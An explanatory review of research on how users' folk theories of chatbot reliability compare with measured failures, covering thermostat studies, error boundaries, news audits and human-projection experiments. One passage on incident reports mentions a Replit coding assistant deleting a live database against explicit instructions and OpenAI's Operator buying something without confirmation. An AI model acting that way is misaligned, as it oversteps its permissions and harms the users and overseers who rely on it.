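# How users' folk theories of AI reliability compare with measured failure patterns

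## Folk theories, mental models and records of failure

People who use chatbots and other AI tools form their own ideas of when to trust them, and use those ideas to decide which tasks to hand over and which answers to check. For example, someone cooking for twelve might ask a chatbot to triple a recipe for four, then shop from the list without checking the quantities. The same person might ask the chatbot about a clause in her lease, then read the answer twice and call a friend who knows housing law. In both cases she assumes that a chatbot gets things right when a person would find them easy and wrong when a person would find them hard, which is reasonable but may be false.

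Beliefs of this kind raise three questions: what people believe about where AI systems fail, how closely those beliefs match recorded failures, and whether anything corrects the mistaken ones. Findings about people may hold for years, but findings about a particular model can be out of date within months, so a failure rate is of little use unless the model is named.

### Folk theories: the case of the thermostat

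*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) explains both halves of the term "folk theory". It is "folk" because a social group shares it and its members pick it up from daily experience or from each other, while specialists get their theories from scientific literature and controlled experiments. It is a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behavior.

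Kempton interviewed Michigan residents and inferred two theories of how the household thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off; the furnace has one speed, so the dial changes only how long it runs. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and a higher setting makes heat flow faster. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and reject the valve theory. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, held the whole valve theory. He compared the dial to a car's gas pedal, and in a cold house he might turn it up high to get warm quickly. Of the 12 people interviewed in detail, two held the whole valve theory and at least three more held part of it. Drawing also on two other small surveys, Kempton guessed that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least some of it.

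Although wrong, the valve theory worked rather well for the people who held it. Walls, furniture and clothes are still cold when the air reaches the right temperature, so someone who comes in from the cold does get comfortable sooner by setting the dial too high for a while. The theory also correctly implies that a lower setting burns less fuel, though the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its shell. One informant's husband, reasoning from the engineers' theory, wrongly thought that turning the heating down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again by morning. The valve theory's drawbacks were mainly needless fiddling with the dial and wasted fuel whenever someone forgot to turn it back down.

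It is less certain how far the theories drove behaviour. Kempton had hourly thermostat records from 26 New Jersey townhouses, and in one of them the setting changed nearly every waking hour, much as the valve theory predicts. But he had no interviews from those houses, and he acknowledged that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* examined the same question using a year of radiator settings from 47 flats. In about a quarter of the households, the residents hardly touched the controls, which is compatible with either theory.

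Whether a theory describes the machine correctly is therefore separate from whether it leads to good decisions, and the second is what matters to someone deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer. A thermostat owner can feel whether the room is warm, but a chatbot user gets no such signal when a summary contains a wrong date.

### Mental models, functional and structural

A mental model is one person's internal picture of a system. Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes the system itself, the accurate description that designers and teachers make of it, the model that a user forms by using it, and the researcher's account of that user's model. In Norman's view, the user's model is usually inaccurate but has to work, and people keep adjusting it until it does. He found that such models are incomplete and unstable. People forget parts of them, confuse similar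 devices, and will do extra physical work to save mental effort.

Norman's evidence came from watching people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on calculators. They pressed the clear button before every problem, often several times, although only one of the three types of calculator needed clearing. One explained that "you never know", and some called their own habits superstitions. Norman still thought the habit was sensible, because a single rule that works on every calculator saves the user from having to remember which ones need clearing. People who use several chatbots have the same reason to prefer one rule for all of them, even if the chatbots fail at different things.

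Norman's scheme rightly separates the researcher's account of a mental model from the model itself, because nobody observes a mental model directly. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting as the methods in use. Each rests on a different assumption about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues also note that researchers often treat "mental model" and "folk theory" as the same thing. The useful difference is that people can state a folk theory and pass it on, while a mental model may stay wordless. Interviews and surveys record what people can state. Asking people to predict an AI's next answer gets closer to the beliefs they act on, which may differ from the ones they state.

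*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), a paper on the large language models behind chatbots, separates functional mental models from structural ones. A functional model covers what a system is good for and how to use it, such as "fine for summaries, poor on dates". A structural model covers how and why it works, such as "it predicts likely words, so it may invent a reference". A wrong structural belief can do harm. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to skip. If he is wrong, he may unknowingly send private data to an outside company. But understanding how a system works does not guarantee that people use it carefully. In an experiment by Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, reported in *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people who had learned how a writing assistant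 worked handed in letters with more grammatical errors than people who had learned only how to use it.

Bill explained his thermostat by comparing it to a gas pedal because homes and cars are full of valves. The nearest familiar thing to a chatbot is another person. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes how people develop a "Theory of Machine" using the habits they use to read other minds, such as asking questions, weighing replies and adjusting their expectations. According to *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, news coverage, marketing and product design also shape these beliefs.

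### The error boundary

To judge a system's reliability accurately, a user has to know which inputs it handles correctly and which it does not. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the two the error boundary. They write it as a function, *f(x, h(x))*, which is true when the system's output *h(x)* for an input *x* is right and false when it is wrong. The user's mental model is a second function, *m(x′)*, which is true when she trusts the system. The prime indicates that she may see different features of the case than the system does. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his tablets, while the hospital's software has only the electronic record.

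When a user expects the AI to be right and it is wrong, she accepts an error, which is overreliance. When she expects it to be wrong and it is right, she rejects a correct answer or spends time checking it.

In the experiments, online workers judged objects on an imaginary assembly line with advice from a simulated AI, Marvin. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, and then lost money on the blue ones. Bansal and colleagues call such a mental model over-fitted because it misses some of the cases where Marvin errs. A worker with an over-general model would distrust all small shapes. A chatbot user who catches an invented court case can make either mistake, by distrusting only citations from that one court or by distrusting everything the chatbot writes about law.

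Users can more easily learn the boundary between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong if a short rule describes it and the rule always holds. A rule can fail to hold because the user cannot see the feature that makes the difference, so two cases look alike to her but only one goes wrong. Language models add another difficulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, can succeed at a task on one run and fail at the same task on the next. Such a task does not fall consistently on either side of the boundary, so the user can at best estimate the probability that the agent will succeed.

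### Four kinds of failure record, and what each misses

Nobody has a complete map of any chatbot's error boundary. Researchers have partial records, each with its own blind spots.

The most common record of failure is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with the anecdotal method, in which a person asks a model a few questions and forms an impression. Most folk theories begin this way. A benchmark is an improvement because anyone can repeat the test and compare models on equal terms, but its questions may differ from the ones users choose to ask. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from readily available datasets,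 and another 27% took some. They give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on that exam is weak evidence that a model can add up the awkward numbers in a user's bank statement.

Rabanser and colleagues observe that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The difference matters to users because they can learn not to give an agent the tasks it predictably fails, but can only guard against random failures by checking everything.

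Annotated logs show what people actually asked. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. Judging whether a conversation failed is hard. Two AI annotators agreed in 86% of cases when they read the raw transcripts, and in 94% when they worked instead from a list of signals, such as the user expressing frustration. Higher agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because annotators who work from the same list can share a mistake. Logs also cannot show whether a user discovered an error after closing the window. In addition, the beliefs being tested influence which tasks users choose. Someone convinced that chatbots cannot count may never ask one to count, so her conversations would contain no counting errors. Logs also become outdated. The WildChat conversations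 date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

Timed studies compare how long people take to complete a whole job with and without AI, including the time spent writing prompts and fixing output. This comparison has become harder to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged the data from its latest experiment with software developers an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI tools. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably makes the tools look less helpful than they are. Some participants ran several agents at once, so there was no clear way to measure how long each task took. Even reliable timings do not show which part of the work the AI got wrong.

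Incident reports record single failures, usually serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite three: a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These cases show how bad a failure can be, which an average does not. They don't show how often failures happen, because nobody counts the sessions without one, and a failure is recorded only if someone notices it and decides to publish it. An incident report can therefore refute the belief that a system would never do such a thing, but it can't support the belief that the system often does.

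### Calibration and discrimination

Beliefs about reliability come in degrees, and they can be scored on calibration and on discrimination. Suppose a user gives each of ten chatbot answers an 80% chance of being right, and eight are right. She is perfectly calibrated, because her confidence equals the share of right answers, but she has no discrimination, because she was as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

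Both properties have standard measures. For calibration, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The user's calibration error is zero. For discrimination, they pair each right answer with each wrong one, here 8 × 2 = 16 pairs, and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, counting ties as half. All 16 of her pairs are ties, so she scores 0.5, which is what guessing would give. A perfect score is 1.

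A second user gives 90% to each of the eight right answers and 40% to each of the two wrong ones. He scores 1 because he rates the right answer higher in all 16 pairs, but his calibration is worse than hers, with an error of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their own answers with people's confidence in those answers, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

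Under the payments in the Marvin experiment, the second user is better off. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and declining the advice earned nothing. The first user correctly believes that the chatbot is right four times in five, but she can't tell which answers are right. If she accepts all ten, she gains 32 cents and loses 32, so she is no better off than without the chatbot. The second user accepts only the eight answers he trusts and earns 32 cents.

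## What users say about when chatbots go wrong

Most people can explain why they do or don't trust a chatbot's answer, though few would give a percentage chance that it is right. Researchers have collected these explanations in focus groups, interviews and surveys.

### Where people think the answers come from

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT. The participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it works, what its character is, and what a user can expect of it. They formed these theories by guessing at the meaning of terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing the chatbot to familiar objects. The theories shaped how participants used chatbots.

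Some users compare chatbots to search engines. In a survey reported in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% of respondents thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought it follows a script. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. A11y Paradise's *AI Mental Model*, an entry in an accessibility glossary, lists similar ideas among blind users, who may think of a chatbot as a "super search engine", a huge database or a machine for predicting words. Some of them also believe that typing a correction into the chat will improve the AI's future answers. The glossary traces this belief to unlabelled feedback buttons, which leave blind users unable to tell what the buttons do.

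The database theory is now partly right, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. It implies that a chatbot will go wrong when its source is missing or out of date, and be right when it has found a good one, so people who believe it will be less wary when they see a link to a respectable page.

### Which tasks people distrust

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. The interviews, held between February and September 2024, were mainly about gender bias, so the researchers chose nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men. Most were young, and the researchers recruited many of them through university mailing lists. When asked about wrong answers, participants in every group said that errors often came up on highly specific or technical topics. They also found ChatGPT better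 at simple, logical or generic requests than at creative ones.

The second belief would be hard to test as it stands, because participants used "creative" to mean different things. One was thinking of programming tasks that require design decisions. Another contrasted factual questions with "societal analysis", which is closer to opinion than to creativity.

The belief about technical topics is clearer and has some support. Gaba and colleagues cite a large test in which ChatGPT did especially badly on questions about law and science. But their interviews suggest another reason people might hold it. Most participants said they could tell when an answer was wrong if they already knew the subject. Suppose a lawyer asks 50 questions about law and 50 about medicine, and the chatbot gets ten wrong in each field. If she spots eight of the legal errors and two of the medical ones, she will think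 it four times worse at law, only because she catches more errors in the field she knows.

Outside their own subjects, participants had weaker methods for checking answers. Some searched Google. Others relied on intuition, and one became suspicious when an answer sounded like "a weird way to say it", a test that would not catch an error in fluent prose.

The stakes mattered too. Seventeen of the 25 were reluctant to recommend ChatGPT to a doctor who was unsure of a diagnosis. For a game show with money at risk, 13 preferred search engines, books or online communities, and six chose ChatGPT, mainly for its speed. But search engines are not always safer. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on false propaganda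 claims to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the claims.

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers, from PhD students to faculty members, who check sources for a living. Participants used chatbots such as ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity for research they had already planned. Each worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions. To keep their behaviour natural, the team did not tell them beforehand that the study was about checking. The study excluded programming, where users have misconceptions of their own.

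The participants had trouble finding out where an answer came from, and the answers did not always match their sources. ChatGPT sometimes gave references in the text, sometimes only a list, and sometimes none. Gemini had a double-check function, but none of the participants using it tried it. The paper's title describes the tool as powerful but not infallible. That is true of every chatbot, so it cannot help anyone decide which sentence to check.

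These studies are difficult to combine. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies of people's mental models of AI, found that some studies evaluate people's understanding of a particular system, while others look for lay theories about a whole class of systems. Most users rely on lay theories, but these are the hardest to check because "AI" as a whole has no error rate. Gaba and colleagues analyzed focus-group discussions, which cannot show whether the participants' theories are true. Checking those theories would require grading chatbots' answers, and the study did not test ChatGPT on the kinds of task its participants complained about.

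### The BBC and EBU news audits

News is one subject with both a large audit of AI answers and a survey of public trust. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in the BBC's first audit, published in February 2025, more than half of the answers had significant errors, and the chatbots had altered or invented about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

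The BBC then ran a second round with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 of the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least a minor one in 81%. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

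Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with about a third for the other three products combined. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

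The database theory explains only some of the errors in the toolkit. A bad lookup explains why Copilot gave NATO 30 members and left out Sweden, since it relied on an outdated Canadian news story from 2023. In two other examples, the assistant found a good source and still got the answer wrong. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died and the page it cited named his successor, Leo XIV. Gemini described American tariffs as covering "fentanyl-related items", while the White House page it cited presented them as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

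The audit also shows which questions most often led to problematic answers. The table gives the share of answers with at least one significant issue other than sourcing.

| Most often flagged | Share | Least often flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump is starting a trade war | 48% | Number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's birthplace | 14% |
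| Reasons for the US bombing of Yemen | 46% | What kept NASA's astronauts in space | 16% |
| Trump's method of calculating the tariffs | 46% | Zelensky's reasons for not wearing suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's reasons for wanting Greenland | 16% |
| Whether climate change is easing | 38% | Whether Türkiye belongs to the EU | 18% |

The theories that Gaba and colleagues heard fit some of these results. The tariff calculation is technical, and the question about Orbán calls for the kind of judgement that one participant thought ChatGPT handled badly. But the earthquake question is short, factual and not technical, and nearly half the answers to it had a serious problem. The question about the astronauts was answered well, even though it concerns spaceflight. According to the EBU, assistants struggle with stories that change quickly, complicated timelines,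 detailed information, and topics where opinion and fact are easily confused. One of Gaba's participants similarly complained that ChatGPT gave no references for newly published topics. The audit used only 30 questions, though, so its evidence for such patterns is tentative.

No later round has replaced these figures. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the 45%. The models behind that figure are now about a year and a half old, but newer models still make errors on facts that change. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, the British fact-checker Full Fact audited five leading models over ten weeks and found persistent failures on civic facts that depend on the date. Its first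 report is titled *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

Other audits have found problems that fact-checking alone would miss. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

### Why a trust rating cannot be compared with an error rate

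In a BBC audience survey published alongside the second audit, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. The EBU calls this confidence misplaced, and for news it clearly was, because the assistants had significant accuracy problems in a fifth of their answers.

It is much harder to say how misplaced the confidence was. The survey reports a share of people and the audit a share of answers, so the difference between the two figures is meaningless. "Completely trust" also doesn't correspond to a specific error rate, since one person might use the phrase while expecting one error in a hundred summaries and another while expecting one in ten. The survey question also covered summaries of any information, which could include emails or meeting minutes, while the audit covered only news.

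Even if a user gave a number, its accuracy would depend on what counts as a failure. If she expected 80% of news answers to be sound, she would be right if only significant accuracy problems counted. The true figure is 55% if any significant issue counts, and 19% if minor issues count too. The accuracy of her estimate would also depend on what she asks. Someone who mostly asks things like where the World Cup will be held has good reason to trust an assistant more than someone following a war.

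A general rating also can't show whether people trust right answers more than wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. Researchers could measure it by showing people the audited answers, asking how likely it is that a journalist found a significant issue in each one, and scoring those estimates against the journalists' ratings.

How much people trust an answer also doesn't show what they do with it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) suggests that people may use an answer even when they doubt it. Only one in four ChatGPT users in the survey it reports say they click through to the links. In a survey described in another Reeves article, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), people's trust in an AI answer depended on the news brands it cited. Users who trust an answer because of the brand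 it cites, and don't open the link, can easily miss the most common problem in the EBU's audit, a source that does not support the claim.

General distrust is no easier to interpret. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used an AI interviewer to ask its users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. gentic.news' *Anthropic Survey of 80,508 Users Reveals AI's Dual Perception* lists unreliability among these users' top concerns. A user with that concern might check every answer or none, and the concern alone doesn't show which answers she doubts.

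### What the public and AI company staff think AI can do

If false beliefs about AI came mainly from a lack of inside knowledge, people who build AI systems should see those systems' present abilities differently from everyone else. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with Anthropic staff. According to a Korean summary of the work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional.

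The public and staff had similar views of what AI can do now, but 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. The figures for the public leave out the 12% to 21% of respondents, depending on the question, who answered "don't know", so the agreement is only among those who gave an opinion. The public respondents also came from an opt-in online panel, which excludes people who don't use the internet.

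This agreement makes it less likely that the public is badly misinformed about AI's present abilities, but both groups could be wrong, since nobody scored their answers against a test. The question was also about ability rather than reliability. Someone can believe that AI writes emails as well as a professional but that one in twenty will contain a wrong date, and she would still have to decide whether to read each one before sending it.

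Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The difference may be because the staff choose more suitable tasks, have better tools or spend less time checking, but we can't tell from the survey figures which of these reasons apply.

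## Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Someone who trusts a chatbot with a recipe but not with a lease is assuming that it makes mistakes on the same tasks people do. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, they tested whether people predict an AI's performance this way, and how doing so harms them when the AI's errors follow a different pattern.

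People also project their own sense of what is hard onto each other. For example, a native speaker who hears a foreigner make a basic grammar mistake may take it as a sign of poor education. That inference might be right about another native speaker, but a learner can find "basic" grammar hard.

### What an easy mistake implies

The model starts from how people judge each other's performance in one field, such as mathematics. A solver's chance of success rises with their ability and falls with the problem's difficulty, as in the statistical models that examiners use to score standardised tests. Almost everyone solves easy problems, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability. Solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, because few weak solvers manage it.

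Suppose strong solvers get 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while weak solvers get 80% and 20%. An observer meets a solver who is equally likely to be either type. The table shows what she should believe after seeing one result, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence.

| Result she sees | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
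|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 40% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 24% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 42% |
| Success on a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

This reasoning works for an AI only if the observer knows which problems are hard for the AI. She usually doesn't, but she has a good idea of which ones are hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that she mixes the two:

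perceived chance of success = *p*(*θ*, *λδ*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*δ*ₐ)

*θ* is the AI's ability, *δ*ₕ is the problem's difficulty for people and *δ*ₐ is its difficulty for the AI. The function *p* rises with the first term in the brackets and falls with the second. The degree of projection, *λ*, is between 0 and 1. When *λ* is 0, the observer judges the problem's difficulty for the AI correctly, and when it is 1, she uses only its difficulty for people.

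The less a user knows about an AI, the more sense it makes to use human difficulty as a first guess about where it will fail. For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this projection an error. A user who ignored human difficulty would not be misled by it, but she would have to learn the AI's record task by task and might give up on a useful tool before she had learned enough.

### Predicting ChatGPT on school mathematics

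To test the model, the economists needed problems whose difficulty for people did not predict an AI's errors. They took 414 multiple-choice questions, from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered the same questions.

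ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. People solved about 95% of the easiest tenth of the questions and 21% of the hardest tenth, but ChatGPT missed roughly a fifth at every level. The number of people who missed a question was therefore almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would miss it. Google's Bard, however, did somewhat worse on the questions that people found hard. The ChatGPT result comes from one old model and does not show whether newer models make more errors on questions that people find harder.

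In December 2023, one group of 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results and another group of 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten questions and, for each, gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the other person had answered it correctly. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions. The instructions did not mention difficulty, and the group predicting ChatGPT was told nothing about human test-takers.

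On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being right, very close to the true figure. But they expected it to answer about 90% of the easiest questions correctly and 65% of the hardest, when its real rate was around 80% on both. When the share of people who missed a question rose by ten percentage points, participants' estimate of ChatGPT's success fell by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 6.5 points when they were predicting a person's success.

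A participant who used these beliefs to decide what to check would have checked answers to hard questions and accepted answers to easy ones, although both were equally likely to be wrong. The group estimated ChatGPT's average accuracy correctly but could barely tell which questions it would get right. Their predictions about ChatGPT accounted for 0.2% of the variation in its results, while their predictions about people accounted for 39% of the variation in people's results. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants because Dreyfuss and Raux scored the predictions about people against the share who had solved each question, but scored those about ChatGPT against a single right or wrong answer, which is harder to predict.

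The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people project human difficulty onto it only about halfway, or that they think of it as someone very good at mathematics, who would have less trouble with hard questions. To compare the two explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the 10% of participants with the highest expectations of the person whose performance they were predicting. The slope in that group was -0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. So participants still seem to have been projecting human difficulty onto ChatGPT, treating it much as they would a talented human.

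The next part of the experiment tested how people react to a single result. Participants made a prediction about a hard question, learned whether ChatGPT had solved a different question, and then predicted again. As the model implies, a success on a hard question raised their expectations more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered them more than a failure on a hard one. The estimated difference was about 13 points for successes but only about 5 for failures.

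People therefore reacted more to an impressive success than to a silly mistake. This may be because they were always predicting performance on a hard question. If people also reason directly from one problem to a similar one, a failure on another hard question would have seemed especially relevant, which would have narrowed the gap between the effects of failures on easy and hard questions.

An earlier experiment found a similar effect, though less conclusively. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), participants checked whether 30 sentences had the right label, "jacket" or "laptop". Three invented classifiers each mislabelled eight sentences, making each 73% accurate. Participants estimated the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were in sentences that people find easy to classify, 73% when they were in difficult ones, and 78% when they were in sentences that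 could have described either product.

But participants had to find the mistakes themselves, and several said they agreed with the label when in doubt. The third classifier mislabelled eight of the ten ambiguous sentences, yet participants accepted 67% of its labels for these sentences. They may have rated it highly only because they missed its mistakes. In the ChatGPT experiment, the screen showed whether the answer was right, so missed mistakes cannot explain the result there.

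### Giving the AI all of the work or none of it

A mistaken belief about where an AI fails matters most when someone has to divide work between the AI and people. Suppose a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI sees it beat her staff on the hard tasks. She concludes that it is more able than they are, expects it to beat them on the easy tasks too, and hands over everything. If she sees it lose, she stops using it. In the economists' model, such a manager never settles on splitting the work, even when splitting is best. But she can refuse the AI forever, because without using it she won't see evidence that would change her mind.

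Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in August 2024 with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. The final decision was whether people or the AI should do ten problems of each type. On average, people would solve 7.8 of the easy problems and 2.3 of the hard ones, and the AI would solve 6.6 of each.

| Division of the work | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
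|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI does all of them | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do all of them | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does the easy ones, people the hard ones | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Before that decision, participants had 60 rounds to learn from. In each round, they saw a problem with a coloured border marking its type and gave it either to a random person or to the AI. They then found out whether their choice had solved it, and earned three cents if it had.

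Fifty-nine participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and produced its sample answers as if someone were typing them. The other 58 used the same AI, called "the black box", and their instructions avoided comparing it to a human. In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group gave all the work to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best split, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

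Overusing the AI was a fairly minor mistake here. It lost people 1.2 successes out of 14.4, while refusing the AI would have lost them 4.3. The groups were also small, with the 34% and 15% representing about 20 and 9 people. An earlier run, with groups of 150 and 159, had also found that fewer people gave everything to the black box, but not that more of them chose the best split. Many participants in that run had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so the economists labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the second run.

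It is less clear that the human-like presentation worked by increasing projection, because it also made people think better of the AI in general. Before making any choices, participants expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and the black box to solve 75%. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for these starting beliefs and still found a difference in how many people gave the AI everything.

However, participants' beliefs after their 60 choices suggest a simpler explanation. By then they put Morgan at 71% on the easy problems and 70% on the hard ones, so on average they no longer expected it to do worse where people do worse. They put people at 72% on the easy problems, so giving Morgan those problems as well would have seemed harmless. The other group put the black box at 61% on the easy problems and people at 69%, which is a good reason to split the work. One result does support the economists'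 account. Participants who rated Morgan highly on easy problems tended to rate it highly on hard ones too, and this link was much weaker for the black box.

Companies present their commercial chatbots more like Morgan than like a black box. If the economists are right, a name and a conversational manner raise trust and also encourage users to expect a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The experiment is too small to show how much a plainer design would help, and it tested only mathematics problems with a fixed success rate.

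### Mistakes that a person would not make

People have expectations about which misunderstandings are reasonable, as well as about difficulty. A customer will repeat herself if a shop assistant mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", but will look for someone else if he brings her a ladder. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people judge chatbots the same way, using Dewey, a real chatbot on ParentData, a parenting website created by the economist Emily Oster.

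Dewey compares a user's question with a list of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. Staff have checked those answers, so when Dewey fails, it typically gives a decent answer to a different question. It measures closeness with a numerical score, which can be high even when a reader would see little connection between the two questions.

The economists chose five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, two users had asked for the same thing in different words and both had received useless answers. One user who wanted to know the best car seat to buy got a comparison of baby food brands. Another got advice to install the seat in the back of the car. Parents gave both answers a median usefulness rating of 1 out of 5. They also estimated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in each way. The median estimate was 0.5% for the baby food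 answer and 13% for the back seat answer.

The main experiment had 905 participants who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. All saw three good answers followed by two useless ones. For 451 participants, the useless answers were the more reasonable misunderstandings, and for the other 454 they were the less reasonable ones.

Both groups lowered their estimates of how often Dewey was right, but the group that saw the stranger mistakes lowered them 80% more, and its trust fell 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it, or about 15 and 6 people.

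Raux (2024), in *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, registered the prediction publicly before the experiment began, so the economists did not pick their main outcome after seeing the data. The pairs were not perfectly matched for usefulness. In all five, raters gave the more reasonable answer a slightly higher average score, about 2.1 compared with 1.8 overall. None of the five differences was statistically significant, and the economists adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, but it may still account for a small part of the effect.

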